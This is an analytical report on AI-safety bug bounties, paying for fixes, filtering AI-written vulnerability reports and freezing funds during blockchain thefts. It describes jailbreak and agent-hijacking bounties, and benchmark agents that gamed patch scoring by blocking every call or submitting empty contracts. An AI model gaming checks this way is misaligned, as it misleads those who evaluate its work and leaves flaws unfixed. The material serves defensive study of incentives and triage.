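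Patrick Levermore argued for such programmes in *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 report for the research group Rethink Priorities. Bounties could bring more people into testing, reveal common ways of attacking a model and produce credible examples of its risks. Levermore also warned that accidents and the spread of harmful knowledge might outweigh these benefits as models become more capable. Current programmes can be criticised for rules that limit who takes part and what the public learns.

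Low pay is the most visible weakness. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in OpenAI's main products can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Reporting a way to hijack an agent earns at most a quarter of the ordinary $30,000 maximum. Some difference is reasonable, because a flaw in OpenAI's servers might expose every user at once. But a thief could use a hijacked agent to spend its owner's money, and testers with the skills Fredrikson describes can earn more elsewhere.

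Strict rules on reproducibility make the real reward smaller than the advertised one. To earn the full $7,500, a researcher must show that a serious problem occurs consistently and recommend clear steps to reduce it. Outsiders may struggle to recommend a good fix because they can't see how OpenAI's models or filters work. OpenAI sets the amount at its discretion, and Anthropic doesn't publish its scoring guide. Researchers who can't predict the decision will value the reward less, just as they would if the company often failed to pay. Publishing the criteria would have little downside as long as the test questions stayed private.

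It is harder to judge whether testers' findings should stay secret. Testers in Anthropic's programme sign an agreement that forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI (2026) also requires an agreement for its biology programme. Companies have a good reason to hide a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model, particularly if it might also work on a competitor's. But if nobody outside can see the reports, other companies can't learn from them and researchers can't check whether similar findings earned similar amounts. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication but says "we buy bugs, not silence". A company could keep the prompts secret and still publish how many reports it accepted, how much it paid and how long the repairs took.

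Rising rewards also pay people to delay reporting what they find. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000, including for GPT-5.5, which was already in the programme. Anyone who had kept a universal jailbreak for that model to themselves since June could gain $25,000 by waiting. Anthropic's top reward has also risen, from $15,000 for the prototype to $25,000 in a later invitation-only test of classifiers, and then to $35,000. OpenAI used a sensible remedy when it raised its ordinary security bounties in November. It promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days, as Pogorelec notes. A standing promise like this, covering a longer period, would remove most of the reason to withhold a finding.

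### Paying for a fix that holds

Bounties for attacks reveal weaknesses that somebody still has to fix. Some programmes now pay outsiders for part of the repair work. SecurityWeek reports that Google's 2026 bounty rules for Android strongly favour reports that include a proposed patch.

BountyBench roughly estimates what AI agents could have earned in 2025 by finding flaws and by fixing them. Zhang and colleagues used 40 flaws for which companies had paid $10 to $30,485, gave eight agents up to three tries at each task, and added up the awards attached to the tasks they completed.

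| | Best agent's success rate | Most earned by one agent | Earned by all eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 12.5% | $3,720 | $9,700 |
| Fixing a known flaw | 90% | $14,422 | $69,508 |

The dollar totals are hypothetical and count a flaw once for each agent that dealt with it. Much of the gap between finding and fixing arose because the agents were given a description of each flaw they were asked to fix. When Zhang and colleagues told them which general type of flaw to look for, the total for finding nearly doubled to $18,705. Finding flaws has since become far easier. By 2026, Project Glasswing's partners were finding thousands of serious flaws, and volunteer maintainers couldn't keep up with the repairs, so a good fix may now be worth more to an owner than another report.

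A fix is also easy to fake, as Huang and colleagues found while building CyberChainBench, the 2026 test on attacked smart contracts. When the score depended only on stopping the original attack, agents inserted a command that rejected every call to the vulnerable function, which also blocked every legitimate transaction. The researchers then replayed past legitimate transactions as well, and gave credit only if the attack failed and all of those transactions still worked.

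Requiring patches to preserve normal use as well as block attacks changed the ranking. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, far more than any other model, but only 1.1% of its patches also preserved normal use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Huang and colleagues rank first at patching, blocked 47.9% and preserved normal use in 23.4%. It would have ranked sixth out of ten on blocking alone. An owner who paid only for blocked attacks would have rewarded Gemini most, even though its patches almost always disrupted normal use.

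The same team had to fix its reward for exploits. An early version gave 30% of the marks to any exploit program that compiled (could be translated into runnable code), so agents submitted empty contracts to collect them. The final version gives no credit unless an exploit makes a profit. A bounty programme that pays a small fee for any well-formatted report encourages the same behaviour.

For the payment agent, the company could test each proposed fix on the attack that prompted it and on 1,000 genuine invoices from the past year. It should also estimate the cost of wrongly blocking genuine invoices. If the company handles 10,000 invoices a month and each one wrongly blocked takes $50 of staff time, a fix that wrongly blocks another 1% costs $5,000 a month. That may be worth paying to fix a flaw that exposes $1 million, but not one that lets a supplier overcharge by a few hundred dollars.

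People who know which attacks and invoices the company will test with can write a fix that handles only those. Secret tests make this harder. BountyBench hid from the agents some of the checks on whether the repaired system still worked. CyberChainBench let agents check a patch repeatedly within a 30-minute limit and counted the best attempt, which is useful for measuring ability but risky as a basis for payment. If a worthless fix has a 10% chance of passing by luck, ten independent submissions have a 65% chance of at least one pass. The company should therefore limit submissions and replace the secret tests regularly. It can publish a digital seal of the tests beforehand, as with a planted flaw, so that it can't change them later to avoid paying.

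Even good tests miss some problems. Zhang and colleagues warn that some patches that passed their tests may have broken other parts of the program or left part of the flaw in place. The company could pay half the reward when a fix passes and the other half after 90 days if no new wording of the same attack has worked by then. The people who built the guardrail need a reward that falls when something goes wrong, rather than a payment for each repair, which would let them earn more by leaving flaws for themselves to fix.

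### Paying for a period without a breach

If the company rents the guardrail from a vendor, it could pay a fee for each year in which nobody breaks through. The vendor would then have a reason to fix flaws, watch for attacks and do whatever else keeps the money safe, without the company having to specify each task.

A year without a reported breach may only mean that nobody attacked the agent, or that nobody did it well. Freysa refused 481 messages before the next one emptied the pool. After those refusals, a statistician who treated the messages as independent and equally likely to succeed could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about one in 160 would succeed. The vendor can also earn the fee dishonestly, by blocking every doubtful invoice or concealing a breach. Tests on genuine invoices can catch the over-blocking. To guard against luck and concealed breaches, the company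 can hire testers to attack the agent at times the vendor doesn't know and report only to the company.

A fee gives the vendor little to lose if the guardrail protects $10 million and the fee is $200,000. The company can ask the vendor to deposit a stake as well, which the vendor forfeits after a breach. Let F be the fee and S the stake. Careful work costs the vendor C and lowers the yearly chance of a breach from h₀ to h₁, and d is the share of breaches that come to light. Careful work pays if

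(h₀ − h₁) × d × (F + S) > C

Suppose careful work costs $100,000 a year and lowers the chance of a breach from 20% to 5%. The table shows the smallest stake that makes the work worthwhile when the fee is $200,000.

| Share of breaches that come to light (d) | Smallest stake |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.47 million |
| 50% | $1.13 million |
| 25% | $2.47 million |
| 10% | $6.47 million |

A small vendor may not have $2.47 million to deposit, even if its guardrail is the best available. Better detection lets the company require a smaller deposit, so spending on testers and on checking past payments also gives it more vendors to choose from.

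The company could pay testers out of the vendor's stake, which would give them a strong reason to look for flaws. It shouldn't give the finder the whole stake, because a vendor that knew of a flaw could ask a friend to report it and get all the money back through the friend. If the finder gets half, the vendor and the friend together still lose the other half. The vendor should also lose less when a tester finds a flaw than when a theft occurs, or it will want to keep testers out. In any case, the contract should let the company choose the testers.

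A thief may find a weakness in December and wait to use it until the vendor gets its deposit back in January, so the company can hold the deposit for a few months after the contract ends. A stronger model may also later expose a flaw that nobody could have found during the contract. Making the vendor pay for that would be harsh, and careful vendors would charge more to cover the risk.

All of this works best when a breach shows up in the accounts. A model may give dangerous advice or reveal a private file without anyone noticing, so d could be very low and the necessary stake impossibly high. For guardrails against such breaches, an owner has to rely mostly on paying for attacks and for fixes that hold.

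## Filtering AI-written reports without losing good researchers

An owner who pays for attacks and fixes also has to check them, and with AI, a plausible report takes almost no effort to write. Elastic, which makes search software, describes this problem in *Agents vs. agents*. A senior engineer there needs 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical report. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Checking them all by hand would take about 700 to 1,400 hours, roughly a full-time job for one engineer.

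Most reports were invalid long before AI could write them. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions to its programme since 2017, or 19%, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. But careless reports used to be easy to recognise. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes AI-written reports that seem convincing at first but contain fabricated evidence, so reviewers can't dismiss them at a glance.

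### From false reports to trivial ones

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its small team opened a bounty programme on HackerOne in 2019. In one week of December 2025, the team received 12 reports through the programme and confirmed none, lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in his weekly email, *Daniel's week* (2025). *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) reports that curl was by then confirming less than 5% of reports. Stenberg announced the closure in January in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), and the programme closed on the 31st. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he had already acknowledged that ending the bounty would put off some highly skilled researchers. He also doubted that it would stop the invalid reports, because many of the senders sincerely believed they were helping.

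In March 2026, the bounty platform Bugcrowd reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Some of the reports came from novices who hadn't checked what their AI agents wrote, and some from software that submitted reports in bulk. Others came from security firms training AI systems. These firms sent weak reports from several accounts and used the Bugcrowd staff's verdicts as free training data on what makes a report valid.

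Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, curl was receiving reports about twice as often as in 2025, but the team was now confirming 15% to 16% of them. Almost every report involved AI. Ending the bounty probably didn't cause the rise in the confirmation rate, since people from more than 20 other projects told him they had seen the same trend. Better AI models are a likelier explanation. The number of reports also rose even though curl had stopped paying for them.

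The number of reports was still growing late in the year. *HackerOne launches h1 Validation to tackle AI flaws* (Knowles, 2026) put the annual growth in HackerOne's submissions at 76% in the spring. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) put it at 130% by the third quarter, although the share of useful reports was improving. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, a month it called the *curl summer of bliss*. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

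In November, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Only one finding was completely wrong. A filter that removed false reports would have let nearly all of them through, so owners now also need a way to turn away true reports of problems that hardly matter.

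### Whom each rule burdens

Many programmes require a working demonstration, and GitHub's *Raising the bar* advises newcomers to prepare one before they submit. This moves work from the reviewer to the sender, but AI has made that work much easier for honest researchers. Stenberg writes that a good demonstration is now "just a prompt or two", though a bad one is also easier to produce. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated demonstrations, compared with 5.1% of others, so somebody still has to run them. The rule can also exclude serious flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys and earned nothing because the reviewers wanted proof that it could have obtained only by breaking in. The company with the payment agent can avoid this by giving researchers a test copy to attack.

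A limit on the number of reports barely hinders an honest newcomer. Immunefi allows new researchers one report every 24 hours until they earn their first payment, which is enough for someone reporting a single serious flaw. But a sender with 100 reports can open 100 accounts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that limits and identity checks work only together, because people evade a limit by creating more accounts, and an identity check alone doesn't reduce the number of reports. HackerOne now requires identity checks for its bounty programmes, and Bugcrowd requires them for those it manages. Such checks can shut out researchers in some countries altogether.

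Reputation thresholds are hardest on newcomers. The Node.js project, which maintains widely used web software, stopped accepting reports on HackerOne from researchers without a track record. This could shut out valuable researchers, since a few newcomers were unusually productive after Google raised its rewards. Bugcrowd instead lets proven researchers skip the queue, which rewards a good record without excluding anyone.

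Filtering senders by their average accuracy can also exclude valuable ones. The curl team confirmed only 11% of the findings in Anthropic's November batch, but an Anthropic researcher had earlier used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. A programme that admitted only senders with a high rate of valid reports might have missed it.

### Choosing a deposit

A deposit makes senders pay for wasting a reviewer's time. Cantina, a platform for blockchain projects, gives $10 and $100 as example deposits. It refunds the money if a report is valid or merely out of scope, and keeps it if the report is "low-effort or AI-generated". Ethereum's form is stricter because it requires the sender to destroy some cryptocurrency before submitting a report, with no refunds.

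Suppose a valid report earns $1,000 and the sender loses a deposit, D, whenever the owner rejects a report. If v is the share of the sender's reports that the owner accepts, each report brings in an average of

v × $1,000 − (1 − v) × D

One sender has an AI agent write every report at almost no cost, and 2% of the reports are valid. Submitting these reports stops being profitable when D exceeds $20 ÷ 0.98, or $20.41. A careful researcher's reports are valid 60% of the time. The last column of the table shows the effect on the researcher if the owner wrongly rejects one in ten valid reports.

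| Deposit | Sender at 2%, no mistakes by the owner | Researcher at 60%, no mistakes | Researcher at 60%, one valid report in ten rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $600.00 | $540.00 |
| $10 | $10.20 | $596.00 | $535.40 |
| $25 | −$4.50 | $590.00 | $528.50 |
| $100 | −$78.00 | $560.00 | $494.00 |

A $25 deposit deters the careless sender and costs the researcher an average of $10 a report. Wrongful rejections cost the researcher another $61.50, $60 of which is lost bounty. If each report takes $550 worth of work, these rejections turn an expected gain of $40 into a loss of $21.50, and the researcher has good reason to leave. To keep good researchers, an owner should therefore worry more about the accuracy of its reviews than the size of a small deposit.

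Refunding honest mistakes, as Cantina does, is kinder to researchers but weakens the deterrent to spam. If reviewers recognise only half of a careless sender's invalid reports as spam and refund the rest, the deposit has to rise to about $41. Cantina's rule against AI-generated reports looks out of date, because a project that applied it strictly would now punish almost everyone who found a real flaw.

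A small deposit can be enough even for a large bounty, because nearly all of the careless sender's valid reports would be about minor flaws. If only one report in 10,000 earned a $1 million bounty and the rest earned nothing, a deposit of about $100 would be enough. If 2% of reports earned the full $1 million, the formula would give about $20,400, which few independent researchers could risk.

Deterring this sender may not be worthwhile. If checking a report costs $75, the owner spends $3,750 to find one valid report among this sender's 50, compared with $125 per valid report from the careful researcher. Spending $3,750 is far too much for a minor bug, but well worth it for a flaw that exposes $1 million.

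### When a barrier helps the attackers

Oyama and colleagues analyse this trade-off by adding two costs to the earlier model of a race between white hats and black hats. White hats pay a participation cost, which represents deposits, demonstrations, identity checks and similar rules, and the owner pays to triage their reports. Black hats don't pay the participation cost because they never submit reports.

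Once the owner has announced a bounty, white hats join until one more could not expect to cover the participation cost. The owner's expected cost is

breach losses + bounties + β × total search effort by white hats

Here β is the triage burden, which combines the number of reports per unit of search effort with the cost of checking each one.

In the main example, there are ten black hats, a breach costs the owner 30 units of money, and the bounty is 20.46. A stricter rule raises the participation cost from 0.1285 to 0.1750, with both values chosen so that the number of white hats falls from 25.8 to 8.8. (The model allows fractions of a person.) The white hats who stay have fewer rivals and each search about 17% harder, but their total effort still drops by 60%. Black hats find a severe flaw first about 41% more often. The owner loses more to breaches but spends less on bounties and triage.

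| Triage burden (β) | Owner's cost before the rule | Owner's cost after the rule | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | −1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | +1.05 |
| 0.6 | 18.65 | 16.48 | +2.17 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | +3.28 |

The rule leaves the owner 1.18 worse off before triage costs. But it also removes 5.57 units of search effort, each of which would have cost β to triage. The rule therefore helps the owner only when β is above 1.18 ÷ 5.57, or about 0.211.

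The threshold rises with the cost of a breach, so owners with more to lose have less reason to want the stricter rule. It is 0.118 when a breach costs 10, 0.849 when it costs 100 and 1.916 when it costs 200. In the last two cases, the stricter rule drives away every white hat and helps only when triage is so expensive that the owner would be better off with no programme at all.

These results assume that the owner leaves the bounty unchanged. In the main example, an owner that keeps adjusting it never gains from the rule. If too many reports arrive, this owner can cut the bounty, which reduces the number of white hats and saves money. A participation cost also reduces their number but makes each remaining white hat more expensive to attract. When β is 0.2, the owner's best response to the stricter rule is to raise the bounty from 17.3 to 19.7, but the number of white hats still falls from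 15.0 to 6.3, and the owner's cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. When β is about 0.302 or more, the best bounty attracts nobody, so the rule makes no difference.

An exception is when white hats would take part for no bounty, because the owner then can't cut it any further. The curl project seems to be in this position. Reports kept coming after it cut its bounty to zero, and it has since had to limit them in other ways.

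A platform could easily miss the damage. In the main example, each remaining white hat's chance of finding a flaw first rises by 36%, so average earnings improve while the owner becomes less safe. Oyama and colleagues suggest a test that uses the owner's records. A rule has certainly helped if its savings on triage and bounties exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. If a breach of the payment agent would cost $1 million and a rule saves $150,000 a year, the owner can be sure the rule helped only if it loses fewer than 0.15 severe reports a year, or about one every seven years. Failing this test doesn't prove that the rule did harm, since black hats won't find every flaw that goes unreported.

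### Why the model may be too hard on the rules

The most doubtful assumption is that the number of reports grows in proportion to search effort. In a real flood of reports, someone who barely searches can send hundreds. The model contains no worthless reports, so it doesn't count the benefit of stopping them, which is the rules' main purpose. The $25 deposit in the earlier example would prevent many reports but discourage very little serious searching. The model also assumes that every report costs the same to check.

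Another assumption is that white hats and black hats look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organisation RAND that put the chance of someone else finding the same flaw at below 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. If black hats rarely find what a departing white hat would have reported, losing that white hat does less harm. The main example also gives black hats about three times as much to gain as white hats, so they usually find flaws first. With smaller gains, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20.

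Correcting any of these assumptions would make the rules look better. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that barriers have a hidden drawback than that the drawback outweighs the benefit. An owner also cannot just compare its own β with 0.211, because the units have no meaning outside the model and nobody knows exactly what a flaw is worth to an attacker.

### Letting software do the first check

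Automated triage lowers β without making it harder for researchers to take part. In Elastic's system, an AI model assesses who could realistically exploit the reported flaw and whether they would gain any access they didn't already have. A separate review makes its own assessment before receiving the first one. If the report looks promising, the system follows the researcher's steps on a temporary computer that shuts down after 30 minutes. A typical report costs about $2 to process. A human still makes the final decision, so the system saves only part of the engineer's 30 to 60 minutes.

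Elastic tried the system on 764 old reports, and the system's decisions matched the staff's 85% of the time. But if Elastic accepted reports at the same rate as Sophos, a program that rejected everything would match the staff's decisions 81% of the time. Elastic doesn't give the share of valid reports that the system would reject, which is the most important figure for an owner. As the deposit example showed, wrongful rejections can drive good researchers away even when taking part is free.

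HackerOne goes further than Elastic and lets AI agents close reports. Lee writes that the agents process close to 50% of all reports, mainly obvious spam and duplicates, and are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler cases. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. Spammers could have an AI agent comment on every rejection, so an owner might do better to make the first check free and require a refundable deposit only for a human review.

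Cheap triage also weakens the case for strict entry rules, because an owner with a low β loses more to extra breaches than it saves on checking. The company with the payment agent is especially well placed to open its programme to newcomers, because a researcher can submit the exact messages and a machine can try them 100 times on a test copy, as the company's definition of a breach requires. If each run costs ten cents, the test costs $10, which a small deposit would cover. A false report fails this test however well an AI has written it, and the $5,000 harm threshold removes most reports that are true but trivial.

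These reports contain messages written to manipulate an AI model, so they are dangerous to any AI agent that triages them. Elastic's agent can't take any outside action, and it never holds the token that gives access to the HackerOne account. The company should apply the same limits and use a fixed rule, rather than another AI model, to determine whether a forbidden payment went through.

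## Delaying and freezing funds during an attack

Even a good bounty programme will miss some flaws, and a thief may find one before anybody reports it. The company's loss then depends on the recovery share, r, which has to reach 75% for a $1 million bounty to compete with an attack on the $10 million fund. The tools that raise r act at different times, and some of what the early ones do is impossible later.

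| Tool | When it acts | What it can do if one transaction takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Check before execution | Before the transaction goes through | Reject it |
| Withdrawal delay or hourly limit | Before the money leaves | Hold the money back, or cap the amount |
| Automatic pause | Seconds or minutes after detection | Stop a second theft |
| Freeze by people | Half an hour to weeks after detection | Stop a second theft, or trap money that is still within reach |

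A blockchain carries out each transaction completely or not at all, so nobody can interrupt one halfway. On 18 April 2026, hackers with suspected links to North Korea attacked a bridge belonging to KelpDAO, a company that issues a token backed by ether. They fed false data to the one outside service that verified transfers to the bridge, then took 116,500 tokens. Runtime Verification (2026) puts the loss at $292 million, all in a single transaction, and notes that the contract holding the tokens worked as designed.

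KelpDAO paused its contracts within 46 minutes, according to BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026). But about eight minutes after the theft, the thieves had already borrowed 52,440 ether using stolen tokens as collateral, according to the timeline in *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026). The pause did prevent a second theft, of 40,000 tokens worth about $95 million, which failed only three minutes after KelpDAO blocked the thieves' wallet.

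### Checks, delays and limits

The fixed rule in Uchibeke's trials, which compared each transfer with the bank's policy, is the earliest kind of check. A blockchain can offer the same protection to every program that runs on it. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, a system made by the company Phylax. The owner of a smart contract writes down conditions that should never occur. The sequencer, a computer that puts transactions in order, simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause one of them. Linea, a network built on Ethereum, added the system to its sequencer in January 2026. Euler, a lending platform that lost $197 million in 2023, uses it to stop any single transaction from turning a healthy loan into one that the platform may liquidate.

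Elem and Talmon write that such checks produce no false positives "by construction". This is true only in the sense that the sequencer drops nothing except what a rule forbids, and a rule can still forbid legitimate transactions. The larger weakness is that a rule covers only the dangers its author thought of. The KelpDAO transfer passed the contract's check because the verifier had approved it.

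A limit works even if no one foresees the attack. If KelpDAO's bridge had released no more than 10,000 tokens an hour, the thieves could have taken about $25 million before the pause. Customers who wanted to move more than the limit would have had to wait, which is presumably why many bridges and exchanges set high limits or none.

The company with the payment agent can be stricter. Suppliers often wait 30 days for their money, so holding every payment above $50,000 for 24 hours would cause little disruption. A thief would split a large sum into payments of $49,000 to avoid the hold, so the wallet also needs a limit on the total it sends each hour. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a theft and stop it. Twenty-four hours is enough during the week, but too short for a payment made on Saturday if nobody checks the account until Monday.

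Delays and limits are useless if the thief can switch them off. The Block's *Circle hit with class action lawsuit over alleged inaction* reports that in April 2026 an attacker gained administrative access to Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, and removed its withdrawal limits before taking the money. ThreatCluster's *Circle's USDC Freezing Policy Under Scrutiny After $285M Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) counts 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes. The company should therefore delay any change to its limits or list of approved suppliers by, say, 48 hours, and alert several people when somebody requests a change.

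### Who can freeze what

Someone must have the power to order a pause or freeze. Elem and Talmon classify these powers by scope (how much a freeze stops) and authority (who can order it), and they distinguish five scopes.

| Scope | What stops | Equivalent for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Transfers by particular addresses | Payments to one supplier |
| Module | One function of an application | Changes to bank details |
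| Protocol | A whole application | Everything the agent does |
| Asset | One token, wherever people hold it | All payments in one currency |
| Network | Every transaction on a blockchain | Every account at the company's bank |

Authority to freeze funds is most concentrated when it belongs to a fixed set of key holders, which may be a single person. It can also belong to a council, which is a committee with emergency powers and usually a written mandate. The slowest option is a vote by everyone with a stake in the system, such as token holders or a network's validators. For the company, the key holders could be two finance managers on call, the council could be a panel that includes outsiders, and the vote could take place at a shareholder meeting.

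An owner can combine pause controls that need one signature with others that need several. Liqwid, a lending platform, gave its core team a switch that needs only one signature and should halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes. A separate group can also pause the markets, but several of its members have to sign.

Elem and Talmon compare the options with a formula for expected cost. For one kind of attack, it is

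expected cost = standing cost + chance of attack × (containment time × rate of loss + disruption)

If several kinds of attack are possible, the owner adds up the second part for each. Disruption is the harm the freeze does to people uninvolved in the attack. The standing cost is the cost of having the power, even in a year without an attack. On a blockchain, people may value a token less if a few key holders can freeze it. For the company, the standing cost would include paying staff to be on call at night and protecting their keys.

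The standing cost is the hardest part to estimate. Elem and Talmon tie it to a network's market value and its community's feelings about emergency powers. To measure those feelings, they ran 271 online posts through a program that scores words as positive or negative, and the average was very close to neutral. They advise treating such costs as an aid to thinking, which seems right because the sample is too small to show how a freeze switch affects a network's value.

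### How quickly and how well freezes have worked

The evidence on containment times is better. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents, of which 601 were technical exploits where a pause or freeze could have helped. Somebody used a pause or freeze in 130 of those 601. These account for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion in losses, so people seem to intervene mainly in the largest thefts. Elem and Talmon also studied 52 interventions whose timing and outcome they could verify.

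| Authority | Usual containment time | Cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | About 30 minutes | 38 | 38.0% |
| Council | 60 to 90 minutes | 9 | 54.4% |
| Vote | Days or weeks | 5 | 87.8% |

This does not show that slow freezes work best. The five votes scored 100%, 100%, 100%, 73% and 66%, so "success" is an average of scores. In the 73% case, validators of the Sui network had frozen $162 million of the $220 million stolen from the exchange Cetus, which suggests that the score is roughly the share of the money saved. But they froze the money before the vote, which only decided what to do with it. Elem and Talmon warn that the group is very small and consists largely of such mixed cases, in which voters recovered money that somebody else had already contained.

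The gap between councils and key holders is also uncertain, because it is based on only nine council cases and the two groups may have faced different kinds of attack. In one of the nine, which was probably typical of the difficulties, thieves used stolen keys to take $50 million from the lending platform Radiant Capital in October 2024, and its council needed almost two hours to pause the platform on every affected network.

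The averages also make freezes look more effective than they usually are. Freezes of a whole application or network saved an average of 40.4% of the money, but the median was only 10.0%. Freezes of single accounts or functions saved an average of 43.5% and a median of 25.8%, and they were slightly quicker, at a median of 90 minutes compared with 114. An owner who can freeze only specific accounts or functions doesn't appear to lose anything by doing so.

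All of these times start at detection, which can come long after the theft. The game network Ronin took six days to notice a theft of $625 million in 2022. The security company Blockaid studied 60 attacks and found that thieves moved the funds in a median of 17 minutes, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026). Key holders who act 30 minutes after the first alert will often find that the funds have already been moved.

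### Choosing who can freeze the $10 million fund

Suppose an exploit drains the fund at $4 million an hour, the wallet has no hourly limit, and the company notices immediately. Each attack also causes $0.3 million of disruption, no matter who orders the freeze. These figures and the standing costs in the table are invented, but the containment times follow Elem and Talmon's data.

| | Key holders | Council | Vote |
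|---|---|---|---|
| Standing cost per year | $0.7 million | $0.2 million | $0.05 million |
| Containment time | 0.5 hours | 1.25 hours | 72 hours |
| Loss in an attack | $2 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Recovery share (r) | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Expected yearly cost, 20% chance of attack | $1.16 million | $1.26 million | $2.11 million |
| Expected yearly cost, 10% chance of attack | $0.93 million | $0.73 million | $1.08 million |

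For key holders and a 20% chance of attack, the calculation is $0.7 million + 0.2 × ($2 million + $0.3 million). A vote saves nothing because the thief empties the fund after two and a half hours. The loss therefore stops at $10 million, although the formula taken literally would give $288 million. Key holders are the cheapest choice when the yearly chance of attack is above about 17%, and a council is cheapest between 3% and 17%.

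The formula treats the chance of attack as fixed, although the choice of authority should influence it. Only the key holders' r, at 80%, exceeds the 75% above which reporting pays better than attacking. A company that expects a 10% yearly chance of attack would choose the council because it costs less, but an attack would then be worth $2.3 million to a finder and a report only $0.9 million. Key holders would match the council's cost only if they deterred enough attackers to reduce the yearly chance of attack from 10% to about 1.3%.

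An r of 80% is also about twice what key holders achieved on average in the real cases. One reason is that thieves usually take money much faster than $4 million an hour. The Drift attacker took more than $270 million in 12 minutes, and a payment agent could send $10 million just as quickly.

This makes the hourly limit more valuable than a faster freeze. With a limit of $1 million an hour, a council that takes 1.25 hours to act loses $1.25 million, so r is 87.5%. Its expected cost falls to $0.51 million at a 20% chance of attack and to about $0.36 million at 10%, less than key holders would cost in either case. The limit also reduces the damage from slow detection. If the theft goes unnoticed for half an hour, r drops to 82.5% for the council with the limit, but to 60% for key holders without one. The company can then leave the power to freeze the whole fund with a council, instead of relying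 on two people to use it in the middle of the night.

### Why Balancer could pause only some of its pools

When the exchange Balancer was attacked on 3 November 2025, most of the losses occurred where nobody had the power to stop the attack. The attacker exploited a rounding error in an old version of Balancer's code. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, put the loss at $128.64 million across six networks in under 30 minutes.

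Balancer had hired a monitoring company, Hypernative, whose automated system triggered emergency controls within 20 minutes of the first alert. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that a minute later, the system had frozen every pool of funds that Balancer could still pause. It couldn't freeze an earlier type of pool because the pause switch on those pools had expired. Balancer had designed the switch to expire after a fixed period to guarantee users that nobody could interfere with their money indefinitely.

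Elem and Talmon suggest that such a switch should expire only after strong evidence that the code is safe, such as a mathematical proof of its correctness or a long bounty programme with no critical findings. AI weakens the case for letting it expire even then, because a new model may find flaws in code that is years old, as Balancer's was. The company with the payment agent has no reason to give up its switch, since none of its suppliers wants an agent that nobody can stop.

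### How a thief got around Sonic's freeze

The attack also worked on other exchanges that had copied Balancer's code. According to Bankless, the attackers took $3.4 million from one of them, Beets, on the Sonic network. Sonic's developers froze the suspected addresses within two hours, which should have trapped the money.

The freeze didn't stop the attacker, because it blocked only direct transfers from the frozen addresses. Many tokens also accept a permit, a signed message in which an owner lets another address move the tokens. The attacker signed permits with the frozen address and used a different address to collect the tokens. Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the funds were lost despite the freeze.

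A payment agent could have the same gap. If the company disables the payment tool but forgets the standing orders the agent has already set up, or a payment authorisation that a supplier can still use, money will keep leaving. The company should rehearse the freeze on a test copy and pay testers for any way around it that they find.

### Stopping a whole network

Halting the whole blockchain is the surest way to close every such gap. In October 2022, an attacker stole a reported $570 million by exploiting a bridge on BNB Chain, a large blockchain linked to the exchange Binance. The network's validators agreed to stop producing blocks, which limited the loss but also stopped every other transaction on the network. According to Rekt, Berachain's validators did the same about two hours into the Balancer attack to protect one exchange that had copied Balancer's code.

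Defenders can replace a broad halt with a narrower freeze once the facts are clear. After an attacker created counterfeit tokens on the Flow network in December 2025 and got away with about $3.9 million, validators halted the network. They then restarted it with restrictions on 1,060 addresses, fewer than one account in 10,000. The company could likewise stop all payments for an hour while it works out which suppliers' records a thief has changed, then resume paying the others.

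Operators can also halt a network before they know who the attacker is. In September 2026, somebody withdrew about $320 million in bitcoin from the Liquid Network and left a message claiming to be white hats. White reports in *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network* that the operators halted the network to make cashing out harder, then tried to make contact.

### The main freezes of 2026

Results in 2026 ranged from no freeze at all to about four-fifths of the money.

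| Target | Amount at stake | First response | Share kept from the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, April | About $280 million | No freeze by Circle in six hours | Little, if any |
| KelpDAO, April | $292 million | Pause after 46 minutes | About 31% of the proceeds |
| Applications on Neutron, September | $9.5 million | Pause shortly after the attack | 81% |
| Binance, October | $6.36 billion | Freeze by Tether after 37 minutes | About 45% by late November |

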